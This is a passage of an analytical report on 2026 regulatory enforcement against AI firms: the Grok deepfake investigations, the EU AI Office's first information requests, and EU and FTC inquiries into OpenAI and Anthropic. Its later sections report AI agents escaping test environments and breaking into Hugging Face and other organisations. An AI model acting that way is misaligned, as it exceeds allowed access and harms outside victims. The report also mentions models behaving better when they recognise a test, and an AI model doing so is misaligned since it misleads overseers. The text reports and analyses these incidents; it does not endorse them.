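xAI has also tried to put the responsibility on users. In July 2026 it sued a South Carolina man whom it accused of using Grok to make child abuse images. Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, notes that the company was at the same time facing lawsuits that blamed xAI for such images.

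X was already in a dispute with the Commission when the scandal began. In December 2025 the Commission fined it €120 million after an investigation opened two years earlier. The Commission found that X's blue checkmarks misled people about which accounts it had verified, its advertising records were inadequate and it didn't give researchers proper access to data. The fine angered the US administration, according to LexisNexis. In February 2026 X asked the EU's General Court to annul it, alleging procedural errors and bias. The court isn't known to have ruled.

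dpa-AFX's *EU-Verfahren* (2026) reports that X nevertheless offered the Commission a plan to fix the violations, which the Commission accepted in July. X can therefore negotiate changes with a regulator's staff while contesting the regulator's authority in public and in court.

The authorities answer that they are enforcing ordinary law. French prosecutors say X must follow French law because it operates in France. Ofcom says it judges whether platforms protect people from illegal content, and that X can respond to any provisional findings before a final decision. The regulator also accepts that blocking a site could harm freedom of expression, and says the law sets a high bar for asking a court to block one.

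X's free speech argument has some merit against the original French case, because a government that can inspect and punish a platform's ranking of political posts could abuse that power. It has very little merit against questions about sexual images of children, which are illegal in the United States too. The French authorities have weakened their position by combining both subjects in one criminal investigation, which makes it easier for X to call the whole case political.

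### Which steps came before the restrictions

X first restricted Grok's image generation on 9 January, when it limited the feature on the platform to paying subscribers. This was a weak safeguard, since subscribers could still use Grok to undress people in images. Ofcom's deadline for an explanation was the same day, and the Commission had issued its preservation order the day before. The ICO and the Malaysian regulator had also contacted X by then.

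X made the more important change on 14 January, when it announced that Grok would no longer edit photos of real people to put them in revealing clothes. It also promised to block such images where they are illegal. IT Brief UK's *Ofcom probes X over Grok deepfake sexual imagery risk* (2026) links this change to criticism from the British government and campaigners. In the previous four days, Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok, and Ofcom had opened its investigation. California announced its own investigation, also on 14 January. US senators had also asked Apple and Google to remove the X and Grok apps from their stores.

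The Commission's formal proceedings, the French search and the ICO and Irish investigations came after 14 January, so they can't have caused either restriction, although X may have expected some of them. The blocks probably threatened X more than the questions did, because they immediately cut off users and other countries could copy them. The promise to block images where they are illegal also suggests X was worried about legal penalties. But so much happened within ten days that it is impossible to tell from the dates how much any one authority contributed.

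The restrictions were also incomplete. In June, *Wired* found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician still accessible on Grok's website, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). They may all date from January or earlier, but guides to getting round the restrictions were also circulating publicly. In its filing for a stock market listing, SpaceX put the legal risks connected with Grok at more than €460 million.

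The repair to X's age gate is much better evidence that regulators' questions can change a product. Ofcom used the information it had gathered to identify a fault in the age gate and told X, which fixed it at once. But Ofcom said the fault wasn't directly related to the reports about Grok that had led to the investigation.

### What searches and preservation orders add

A company's lawyers can spend weeks answering a regulator's questionnaire. Their answer sets out the company's official position and includes the documents the company considers relevant. If an employee warned in December that Grok was undressing children in images, and a manager decided to leave the feature on, the regulator may learn of this only if it asks exactly the right question and the company answers honestly.

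A preservation order makes the company keep those messages so that the regulator can demand them once it knows what to ask for. The Commission's order to X came within about two weeks of the first wave of images, before routine deletion was likely to have removed much of the evidence. The order also makes any later gap in the files suspicious. But the Commission still has to ask for the documents, and it can't easily tell whether X has kept everything.

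Vergnolle cites leaked internal documents, described by *The Washington Post*, which suggest that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. A regulator could get that number with a questionnaire, but would probably need emails to find out who had asked for more staff and why they didn't get them.

Regulators can obtain some important evidence without using legal powers. Virginia and Oregon, for example, quote safety instructions that xAI had apparently published online. The instructions tell Grok to presume that users have good intentions, and not to assume that the words "teenage" and "girl" refer to a minor.

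In a search, investigators choose what to take, and the company has no time to prepare. They can copy an employee's messages before the company has judged whether those messages help or harm it. The French prosecutors had particular reason to search, since X had already refused to hand over its algorithm. They needed to suspect a crime first, whereas the Commission and the ICO can send questions with much less justification.

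It isn't clear what the prosecutors found in their Paris search. In February they listed seven suspected offences. In May the Paris prosecutor's office (2026) published a longer list that added unlawful collection of personal data, failure to keep such data secure and violation of the secrecy of electronic correspondence. Files from the search or new complaints may have led to these additions, but the prosecutors haven't explained them.

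A search is also limited to what the company keeps in the building or can open from there. The people who designed Grok's image tool and decided how to restrict it probably work in the United States, where French police can't search offices. After the Justice Department's refusal, the investigating judges may have to rely on the seized files, witnesses in France and whatever X chooses to give them.

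## The EU AI Office's first requests to model developers

In the Grok case, the European Commission is questioning X as the operator of a large platform. Under the AI Act, it can question the developer of any general-purpose AI model on the EU market, whether or not that developer runs a platform. The Commission's AI Office first used this power on 24 August 2026, three weeks after the power took effect, by sending requests for information (RFIs) to companies in the United States, Europe and Asia.

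The letters and the list of recipients are confidential. Much of what is public comes from Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, who described the requests in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Mätzler gives another account in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler founded Prighter, which represents developers before the AI Office, and so knows the process firsthand, but the firm stands to gain business if developers worry about these letters.

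### The duties behind the questions

Article 53 of the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation ready for the AI Office and to give information about their models to companies that build products on them. Developers must also have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of their training data. Open-source developers are exempt from most of the documentation requirements, but they still need the copyright policy and the summary.

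Article 55 adds duties for developers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. These developers must test their models for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from attackers.

These duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission couldn't enforce them for the first year. Models already on the market when the duties began generally have until August 2027 to comply, according to WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's blog. A developer that has published nothing about one of these older models may therefore not be breaking the law yet.

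During that first year the AI Office relied on "technical compliance dialogues", in which its staff discussed the rules with developers. The European Commission's answer page *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls these talks "a first tool of choice". The office planned to continue them after August 2026 and to use its formal powers where they weren't enough.

### From a conversation to a fine

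The current legal texts, in the European Commission's *Article 91*, *Article 92*, *Article 93* and *Article 101*, provide for five steps:

1. Structured dialogue: the AI Office can hold formal talks with the developer before it sends a request. This step is optional, and the office can repeat it before steps 3 and 4.
2. Request for information (Article 91): the Commission asks for documents and answers. Lawyers can send the answer, but the developer remains responsible if it is false or incomplete.
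3. Evaluation (Article 92): the AI Office can test the model, or the Commission can appoint independent experts to do so, if the written information is insufficient or if the office is investigating a systemic risk. It must first consult the AI Board, where the EU countries sit.
4. Measures (Article 93): the Commission can tell the developer to comply with certain duties, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the developer offers commitments to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.
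5. Fine (Article 101): the maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million figure applies to companies with a turnover below €500 million.

The Commission doesn't have to go through all five. For example, it can fine a developer over a false answer without ever testing the model. It can also order interim measures before it opens a case, such as keeping a model off the market. The detailed rules, in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), allow this if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and initial evidence of a breach.

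A fine takes longer because the Commission must first send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages plus annexes. The developer can see the documents behind the findings, with business secrets removed, and can later ask the EU's Court of Justice to cancel or reduce the fine, though the court can also increase it. Article 94 gives developers further procedural rights taken from an EU regulation on product inspections, according to a recital on the legal website Springlex.

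The Commission normally has five years from the end of a breach to impose a fine. Each request for information restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years, not counting time spent in court. A request can therefore give the Commission more time to impose a fine even if the company's answer is useless.

### Whether a company can ignore a "simple" request

Mätzler reports that the August letters were titled "Simple request for information". Under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the Commission can fine a company for ignoring a formal decision but not a simple request.

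The AI Act does not distinguish simple requests from other kinds. Article 91 describes only one kind, and neither it nor the implementing regulation uses the word "simple". Article 101 allows a fine when a developer "failed to comply with a request", so on a literal reading the Commission could fine a company that ignored the first letter.

The Commission seems to be following the gentler procedure it uses for platforms. Euractiv explains that if a company doesn't answer, the Commission can send a second request, and the company risks a fine if it ignores that one too. The Act partly supports this approach. Under Article 91, a request must warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, but it doesn't have to warn of fines for not answering. A company fined for ignoring a first request could argue that it hadn't been warned.

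On either reading, a developer that intentionally or negligently gives a false or incomplete answer can be punished straight away. Oddly, if the Commission keeps to two letters, a company that answers the first carelessly in September runs a bigger risk than one that ignores it and waits for the second.

Under Article 101, the 3% maximum fine applies to unanswered requests as well as breaches of the main duties. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) puts the maximum for failing to answer at 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, but Article 101 has no such lower tier.

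### Theft, outside testers and monitoring

Virkkunen told Euractiv that one set of questions was mainly about how developers prevent people or AI systems from stealing their models. A model's weights are files, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards or monitoring.

The security measures in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to meeting the Act's requirements, include strict control over who can log in to which systems and a second proof of identity besides a password, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. A developer can easily confirm in writing that it has such measures, but the AI Office will find it much harder to judge from the reply whether they would stop a skilled thief or a dishonest employee.

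The Commission also asked how much access developers give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor the use of a model after release. The question about recommendations may produce the most informative answers. A developer can describe its monitoring in general terms, but it has to give examples to show that it listens to outsiders, and the AI Office can ask those outsiders whether they agree.

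It isn't clear how many companies received the security questions. Euractiv reports that more than 30 companies received the copyright questions. AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) and Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) give the same figure for all the requests together. Mätzler writes that developers of models with systemic risk received "additional questions", so they may have received a longer version of the letter sent to everyone else.

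### The dispute over training-data summaries

The other set of questions was about how companies comply with EU copyright law. It arose from a dispute over the training-data summaries that Article 53 requires. Authors, photographers and news publishers want to know whether a developer has used their work, and the summary is meant to help them find out. The AI Office published a template for the summary in July 2025.

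Many developers didn't use the template. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* quotes the document Google published with its Gemini 3 model. The document lists categories such as "other datasets that Google acquires or generates in the course of its business operations". A novelist can't tell from this whether Google has used her books. In January 2026, Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data* reported that several large developers were still giving vague descriptions, while the model-sharing site Hugging Face had filled in the template. Euractiv found that by August many developers had published only sketchy information or none.

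Developers have two obvious reasons to be vague. A detailed list of data sources would help rivals copy a good mix of data, and it would help copyright holders sue. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) describes developers as fighting for more freedom to obtain and use data so that they can gain an edge. The Act accepts that developers can protect trade secrets. The risk of lawsuits is a much weaker excuse for withholding the summary, because one of the summary's purposes is to help copyright holders enforce their rights.

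Even a completed template has serious gaps, and nobody audits the answers. Open Future, which campaigns for open access to knowledge, criticizes the AI Office for accepting broad ranges instead of asking for precise figures. Maynard, who compared several published summaries, points out that developers have to report whether they used a type of source but not how much of it they used. A company that trained almost entirely on licensed text ticks the same box as one that licensed a single collection.

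Some researchers doubt that better lists would achieve much. Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, argues that outsiders also need to know the practices, standards and reasons behind a dataset. For instance, a list might show that a developer used a copy of the public web, but not which pages the developer filtered out or why. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) notes that academics had promoted data disclosures as nutrition labels for AI. The AI rules compare poorly with food labelling, because outsiders cannot test a model to check its training-data summary the way a laboratory can test food to check its label.

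A request for information can fill some of these gaps for the regulator. Article 53 requires technical documentation that covers where the data came from and how the developer selected and cleaned it, and the Commission can ask for more. But the answers are confidential, so a novelist benefits only if the Commission uses them to make the developer publish a better summary.

### Who received the requests

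Virkkunen said the Commission sent the copyright questions to developers that hadn't published the training-data form and to developers that hadn't answered its informal questions about copyright. It sent the security questions to only some developers of the most advanced models, because it had already been talking very closely with some of them for months. Euractiv asked Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral whether the Commission had contacted them, and none replied immediately.

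Before the powers took effect, Christoph had expected the Code of Practice to make a difference. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI had signed it, and Meta was the best-known developer that hadn't. In its guidelines, the Commission promises signatories more trust and warns other developers to expect more requests and more detailed questions.

Signing the code may well have helped companies avoid the security questions, since a signatory has more to discuss with the AI Office and so is more likely to have been in close dialogue with it. Signing offered less protection on copyright. The code has a chapter on copyright policy, but the training-data summary is a separate legal duty, which signatories can neglect as easily as non-signatories. Google had signed the code and still described Gemini 3's data in very broad terms. The Commission hasn't named the recipients of its requests,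 so outsiders can't check whether it was stricter with non-signatories.

It makes sense not to ask companies for information they have already given, but the fines in Article 101 apply to false answers to a formal request and probably don't cover what a company says in an informal conversation. If so, a developer that talked to the AI Office early has made its claims about security at less legal risk than a competitor that had to make them in reply to a formal request. The Commission could correct this by asking the developer that talked early to confirm its main claims in a short formal answer.

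### What has followed

The deadline for the August answers isn't public. The implementing regulation sets no standard period, and the Commission can extend a deadline if the company asks in time and gives good reasons. As of December 2026, no company's answers to these requests have become public, and the Commission isn't known to have fined anyone or ordered any changes because of them.

There also doesn't appear to be a public count of developers that published their training-data summary after receiving a letter. Such a count would be a fairly simple test of whether the requests worked, since anyone could compare the dates of the summaries with 24 August. The timing would be better evidence than in most cases like these, because the Commission singled out companies that had gone up to a year without publishing a summary.

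The Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions about agents that broke into other organisations, and was still assessing their replies in early December, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

In an open letter summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, three campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell urged EU leaders to follow up the AI Office's requests with evaluations, removal from the market and fines where necessary. They also argued that the EU must be able to check what developers report, such as the computing power they use and their test results, because the strictest duties currently depend on developers' own declarations.

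The AI Office has other ways to check developers' answers. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* describes a secure tool for whistleblowers who work with developers, and a separate channel for companies that build products on someone else's model. An engineer who knows that an answer left out a failed security test could report it through the whistleblower tool, and the developer might then face a fine for the incomplete answer as well as for the poor security.

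### What access to a model could reveal

Suppose the AI Office asks how often a model refuses to help with a cyberattack, and the developer replies that the model refused 99% of test requests. That figure depends on which requests the developer chose and how hard its testers tried to get around a refusal. It may also depend on a separate filter that blocked some requests before they reached the model.

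Under Article 92, evaluators can send the model their own requests through an API, a connection that lets software prompt the model. That would show whether the 99% figure holds for different prompts, but it might not show whether the refusals come from the model or the filter. The difference matters a great deal if someone steals the weights, because the thief would run the model without the filter.

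Evaluators who have the weights can run the model without the filter. They can also train it a little further to see how quickly its refusals disappear, as someone who stole the weights might do. The implementing regulation expressly allows the Commission to ask for the weights, and for access to the source code and the computers that host the model. The Commission can also ask for the ability to "inspect and modify the system state" while evaluators interact with the model. Evaluators might use this to look for signs that the model recognises a test and is behaving better than usual.

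Evaluators can get as much access as the developer's employees have, and the Commission can make the developer switch off logs that would record what the evaluators do. Otherwise the developer could use the logs to collect the test questions and train the model to pass the tests.

Access to the hosting computers could also help verify answers to the questions about theft. For example, if a developer wrote that only a few engineers can copy the weights, the permission settings would show how many accounts can do so.

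Regulators still need documents to answer some questions. If a model reproduces a page of a novel, the page was almost certainly in its training data, but the page may still have been there if the model fails to reproduce it. Testing a model also can't show whether an employee warned managers about a risk before release.

An evaluation also has legal consequences that a written answer doesn't. Article 93 lets the Commission enforce Article 53 directly, so it can require a developer to publish a missing training-data summary on the basis of documents alone. That provision doesn't mention Article 55, which contains the security duties. For those, the Commission can require a developer to reduce a risk only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". So if a developer's answers reveal that its weights are easy to steal, the Commission apparently has to evaluate the model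 before it can require better security, although it could fine the developer or restrict the model without an evaluation.

If a developer's answer is vague, the AI Office can conclude that the written information is insufficient and ask for access to the model to evaluate it. A developer that wants to avoid this therefore has a reason to answer fully. The AI Office is not known to have carried out an evaluation under Article 92.

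### The AI Office's strengths and weaknesses

One reason to doubt the AI Office is its size. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament the office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds. That unit has to understand the most advanced models well enough to notice what a developer has left out. Christoph considers the office badly under-resourced and cites a recommendation by Pour Demain, one of the groups behind the open letter, that at least 160 people should supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

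The office was recruiting about 40 more contract staff in September 2026, including technologists and lawyers, according to Forkast News. It can also draw on the EU's cybersecurity agency and outside experts. But when the Commission appoints an expert, it has to consider whether that person has had contracts with any developer in at least the previous 12 months. This is a sensible protection against bias, but it is likely to exclude some of the best candidates because, according to Christoph, few people are qualified to test leading models.

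Politics could slow the office down too. Most of the leading developers are American, and Digital Watch warned that enforcing the data rules could cause tension with the United States. The Commission's €120 million fine on X had already angered the US administration. Within Europe, *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) describes an October debate in which members disagreed about how far governments should regulate AI and how much responsibility developers should bear. The Commission has also withdrawn a proposed law on liability for harm caused by AI, and defended that decision when members asked it to bring the proposal back.

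However, the European market and the possible fines are big enough that a large developer selling to European businesses can hardly treat the Commission's letters as optional. Christoph calculates that 3% of turnover would exceed €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. A developer could also lose its European customers if the Commission restricted its model, which the Commission can do before a case ends.

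A developer also can't change its regulator under the AI Act by moving to another member country, because the Commission supervises general-purpose models for the whole EU. Under the GDPR, OpenAI changed its regulator by moving its legal base to Ireland.

The Commission's record under the DSA suggests that enforcement may be slow. It opened a case against X within months of gaining its powers over large platforms, but as Christoph notes, none of its early cases led to a fine in the first year. The fine on X took two years. At that pace, a decision based on the August 2026 requests might arrive in 2028, when the developers will probably have replaced the models it concerns. The Commission could request that a developer restrict a model much sooner, but it would need enough confidence in its 40 specialists to defend the request in court against a developer with far more of them.

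The office has the least leverage over developers that release their model weights and do little business in Europe. Fining them or recalling their models would have the same limits as Italy's ban on DeepSeek.

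## OpenAI and Anthropic questioned over agents that broke into other organisations

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. (An agent is a model that uses software tools to work through a task on its own.) Later that month, Anthropic announced that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests, the earliest in April. Neither company had meant its models to attack real targets.

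The European Commission's AI Office and the FTC have since demanded information from both companies. In most earlier cases, regulators wanted facts that a developer had kept to itself. OpenAI and Anthropic had already published long accounts of what went wrong, which raises the question of what a regulator can still gain by questioning a company that has disclosed its problems.

### What the companies disclosed on their own

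On 16 July, Hugging Face announced a significant breach and said that an autonomous AI agent had carried out the whole attack (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*). OpenAI's monitoring flagged unusual activity on 19 July, and the company connected it to the breach on 20 July. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible.

OpenAI released more details over the following five weeks. On 28 July it disclosed that its models had also used four accounts on four other online services during the incident, and a few more during other tests. The next day it said that the security firm CrowdStrike and two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, were helping with the review. On 26 August it published a full technical report, and METR and Redwood Research published their own findings the same day.

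The summary that came with OpenAI's report, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), says that one of the company's teams saw signs of the problem in late May, about six weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face. These signs included agents reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July weren't aware of the full significance of what the agents were doing.

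Regulators usually need compulsory powers to learn what staff knew before something went wrong. OpenAI published this in its August account without a court order, but had not included it in its July announcement or the updates that followed. It also chose what to leave out of the August account.

Anthropic began reviewing 141,006 test runs on 23 July because of OpenAI's announcement, and it had found all three incidents by the next day. On 27 July it notified the three organisations and Irregular, the company that ran the test environment. It disclosed the incidents publicly on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Neither of the two organisations it had managed to reach by then had noticed the intrusion. Without the review, probably nobody outside Anthropic would have known that an AI model was responsible.

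Anthropic also wrote that the incidents had more to do with mistakes in setting up the tests than with the models' values. This may be right, but a company that sells the models has reason to prefer that explanation. Anthropic planned an independent review by METR, with access to all the transcripts, which would be a better check than its own opinion.

On 31 July a Commission official told reporters that both companies had also informed the Commission of the incidents "bilaterally before they become public", according to *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*. OpenAI found the link to Hugging Face on 20 July and announced it on 21 July, so if the official's account is accurate, it had only about a day to inform the Commission.

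These reports to the Commission may not have been voluntary. Article 55 of the AI Act, as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, requires reports of serious incidents "without undue delay". *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the rule covered the Hugging Face incident but may not cover future ones. A company loses little by reporting when it is unsure whether the rule applies, since the Commission doesn't treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing.

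OpenAI has filed a formal report about a different incident, in which its models hijacked a German wiki. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* calls this the first serious incident report since the Commission gained its enforcement powers, and classes the incident as one that did no damage. The Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said the Commission was still in close contact with OpenAI.

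### The Commission's requests

The AI Office judged the documents OpenAI and Anthropic had provided voluntarily insufficient and sent both companies requests for information, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) summarises the Euronews article at length.

A response can be "insufficient" without being evasive. The fines for false answers probably don't cover documents that a developer volunteers, so the AI Office had a reason to ask even for facts it already had.

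Sources differ on whether these were the letters of 24 August or a later set, but remarks by Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, point to August. On 9 October she told the AI Act's Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts, that the first requests had gone to developers of the most advanced models. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the requests covered three topics. In a speech in Dublin on 14 October, Virkkunen listed security, outside evaluation and monitoring, much as she had described the August letters to Euractiv. The security questions included whether models run in environments they can't break out of.

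The AI Office very likely had the July incidents in mind when it wrote the August letters. Mätzler reports that the extra questions for developers of models with systemic risk concerned their duties under Article 55. OECD's *EU Warns of Security Risks as AI Systems Escape Test Environments* (2026), an AI-written entry in an incident database, records a warning from Virkkunen and other officials about escaped models. The entry is dated 25 August, the day after the letters went out.

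Stanciuc, relaying a Bloomberg report of 4 December, dates the requests to October and describes narrower questions. The Commission wanted more detail on the breaches and to know whether they had affected any organisations in the EU.

The most likely explanation is that the AI Office wrote twice, first about containment in general and then about these breaches. OpenAI published its technical report two days after the August letters, so if the AI Office counted that report among the insufficient documents, it must have sent the relevant request later. But the Commission hasn't confirmed that it sent two rounds of requests. October may just be when journalists learned of them, since Virkkunen's Dublin speech and the Euronews article both date from 14 October.

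The question about EU organisations probably has a legal purpose, because the Commission's case is stronger if someone in the EU was a victim. Anthropic didn't name the three organisations in its post, so outsiders can't tell whether any of them is European.

The AI Office also has to consider undisclosed incidents. Euronews reported that members of the Scientific Panel warned Virkkunen that many incidents may go unreported, and that leading developers were building ever more powerful models with inadequate security. Walker (2026), in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*, writes that by late September OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were looking into tens of thousands of potential security incidents. Many may be trivial, but a regulator that asks only about Hugging Face and Anthropic's three cases will learn nothing about the rest.

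On 4 December, Bloomberg cited people familiar with the matter as saying that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies and could open them that month or in January. But a Commission spokesperson said it had only sent requests for information and was "currently assessing the replies received from both OpenAI and Anthropic". Opening proceedings would not mean that the Commission had found a breach.

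### Whether the AI Act covers a test

A developer in this position has a serious argument that the AI Act doesn't apply. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Its definition of a general-purpose AI model, reproduced in Springlex's *Preamble Recitals*, also excludes models used for research or prototyping before release.

Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". In his view, lawmakers never anticipated agents that escape during a test. He called it "a bit of a stretch" to argue that a company has put an agent into service when the agent has escaped.

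A Commission official accepted part of this, telling Euronews anonymously, "We won't enforce in the testing phase." But the official said the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, and that this had happened in the Hugging Face incident. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and Euronews reported that the incident affected customers in the EU. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

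Scannell has the stronger argument. A model developer's duties depend on whether it has put the model on the market, not on where an unreleased model does harm. The comparison with a virus supports him. A laboratory that lets a virus escape may well be liable to the people who fall ill, but the escape doesn't put the virus on the market.

The Commission has a stronger argument, which is that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, as Bloomberg's sources said. Under Article 55, a company whose model has systemic risk must assess and reduce the risks that may come from developing, selling or using it. The company must also test the model for dangerous behaviour, and both companies were measuring how well their models could hack. It would be odd if the Act required developers to run such tests but didn't require them to take care in doing so.

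The strength of this argument depends on the model. According to OpenAI, a research model that it never intended to release was mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in, and the exemption fits that model well. But GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and copied some private test data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. OpenAI described only the research model as unreleased. Euronews reported that the incidents happened before the models were on the EU market, which is doubtful for Sol. If Sol was already on sale in the EU, OpenAI wasn't testing it before release.

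OpenAI could reply that it was testing a version with weaker safeguards, which no customer could use. Anthropic could say the same of Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5, the models in two of its three incidents. An internal research model caused the third. A court might accept this argument, but that would leave a large gap in the law, because a developer could escape its duties for any model by switching off the safeguards and calling the result a test.

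The companies could also object to the timing. The incidents took place before 2 August 2026, when the Commission's enforcement powers began, although the duties had applied for a year. It is unclear whether it can fine a company for a failure in July. The Commission could avoid the problem by investigating whether the companies' containment was still inadequate after 2 August, or by pursuing any false answers to its requests.

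### The FTC's demands

An FTC spokesperson confirmed on 30 September that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over the safety of their products. *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* (Ruberry, 2026) calls the investigation the first major US regulatory action after the reports of rogue AI. A day before the FTC's confirmation, leading AI companies had signed a pledge at the White House to police themselves.

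If Walker is right that the FTC's investigation began before 21 July, the FTC can't have opened it in response to OpenAI's announcement. CBS News reports that the investigation began in the summer, which is consistent with Walker's account. The incidents may still have changed its focus, because the FTC asked about them directly in the demands that followed.

On 14 October the FTC sent civil investigative demands (CIDs) to both companies. Each was more than 50 pages long, compared with 20 pages for the demand to OpenAI in 2023. The FTC asked for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to Curi, citing a person familiar with the investigation. The same person said the FTC planned to make top executives testify and to send demands to other AI organisations later.

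Testimony could be particularly useful on what OpenAI's staff saw in May. OpenAI might state in writing that the information didn't reach the leaders who handled the July incident, but an investigator questioning a witness can ask who decided not to pass it on, who else knew, and whether anyone raised it again before the tests resumed.

Demanding information from third parties would let the FTC compare accounts. Curi doesn't name them, but companies that run or review safety tests would be obvious candidates. Anthropic, for example, blamed its incidents partly on a misunderstanding with Irregular. Each company has its own records of what it told the other, and the FTC would need both sets to decide who was at fault.

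The FTC is relying on consumer protection law, which avoids the dispute over research because the FTC Act has no exemption for models under test. But connecting a break-in at another company with harm to consumers is difficult. To prove that a practice is unfair, the FTC must show that the practice causes consumers substantial injury that they can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by the practice's benefits. OpenAI wrote that the incident didn't affect its customers' data or its products. The obvious victims were Hugging Face and its users, who weren't acting as OpenAI's customers.

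Deception may be easier to prove, because the FTC can compare what the companies told customers about safety with what their staff wrote internally. That would explain why it asked for marketing materials, as it had in 2023. A general claim that safety is a priority is probably too vague to be false, but a specific one, such as that the company can contain its models during tests, would be much riskier if engineers already knew of exceptions.

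The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, has said that unsafe AI systems should not be released. He has also accused AI companies of trying to panic the public so that policymakers will build a regulatory "moat" against smaller competitors. These views are compatible, since a company can exaggerate distant dangers while playing down present ones. Internal documents could provide evidence of either practice.

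Ferguson also co-chairs President Trump's Super Intelligence Force, a government group on AI. In early October the group told AI companies to report incidents immediately and fix them, after what it called Anthropic's "fraudulent" use of government systems. His two roles make it somewhat harder for outsiders to tell whether any new safety measure OpenAI or Anthropic agrees to this winter is a response to the FTC, the White House or both.

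### How the companies replied

OpenAI said it would "engage constructively with the FTC", according to *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* (Stanciuc, 2026). It had also used the phrase "engage constructively" about the state attorneys general in June. Stanciuc found no statement from Anthropic in the coverage. Neither company responded immediately when Bloomberg asked about the European case.

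OpenAI and Anthropic both answered the Commission, its spokesperson confirmed. Their replies are confidential, so it isn't known whether they objected that the Act doesn't cover tests. A careful lawyer would probably have advised them to answer and object in the same letter. That would remove the risk of a fine for silence and let them still make the argument if the Commission opened a case. DeepSeek instead denied jurisdiction in Italy, which led to a ban the next day.

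Neither company appears to have petitioned the FTC to withdraw or narrow its demand. They may be negotiating the terms privately with FTC staff. As of December 2026, the FTC doesn't appear to have announced a complaint or settlement, which is unsurprising less than two months after it sent such long demands.

The companies made their most urgent changes before either regulator sent a formal demand. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, the day it found the first suspicious transcripts. By 28 July, OpenAI had deactivated the research model and restricted access to it. By late August, it had also delayed some of its training and begun to build more isolated test environments. The incidents alone are enough to explain these steps. The Commission was due to gain new powers on 2 August, which may have added some pressure, but there is no direct evidence that it did.

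On 28 September, two days before the FTC confirmed its investigation, OpenAI also announced that it would halt the release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model after poor results in safety tests. OpenAI may already have known about the investigation, but the test results are a sufficient reason to hold back the model.

### How the two demands compare

| | AI Office | FTC |
|---|---|---|
| Legal theory | Failure to assess and reduce the risks of advanced models | Unfair or deceptive treatment of consumers |
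| Known questions | Containment, outside evaluation and monitoring; details of the breaches and any victims in the EU | Security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies |
| Time since OpenAI's announcement | Five weeks, if the August letters count; otherwise ten to twelve | Twelve weeks |
| Known answers | Both companies had replied by 4 December | None |
| Publicity | Virkkunen described the requests without naming the companies in Dublin; a spokesperson later confirmed both had replied | A spokesperson confirmed the investigation, then the demands |
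| Main legal obstacle | The exemption for research and testing | The link to consumer harm |
| Possible penalty | A fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Usually an order to change its conduct, with fines if the company breaks it |

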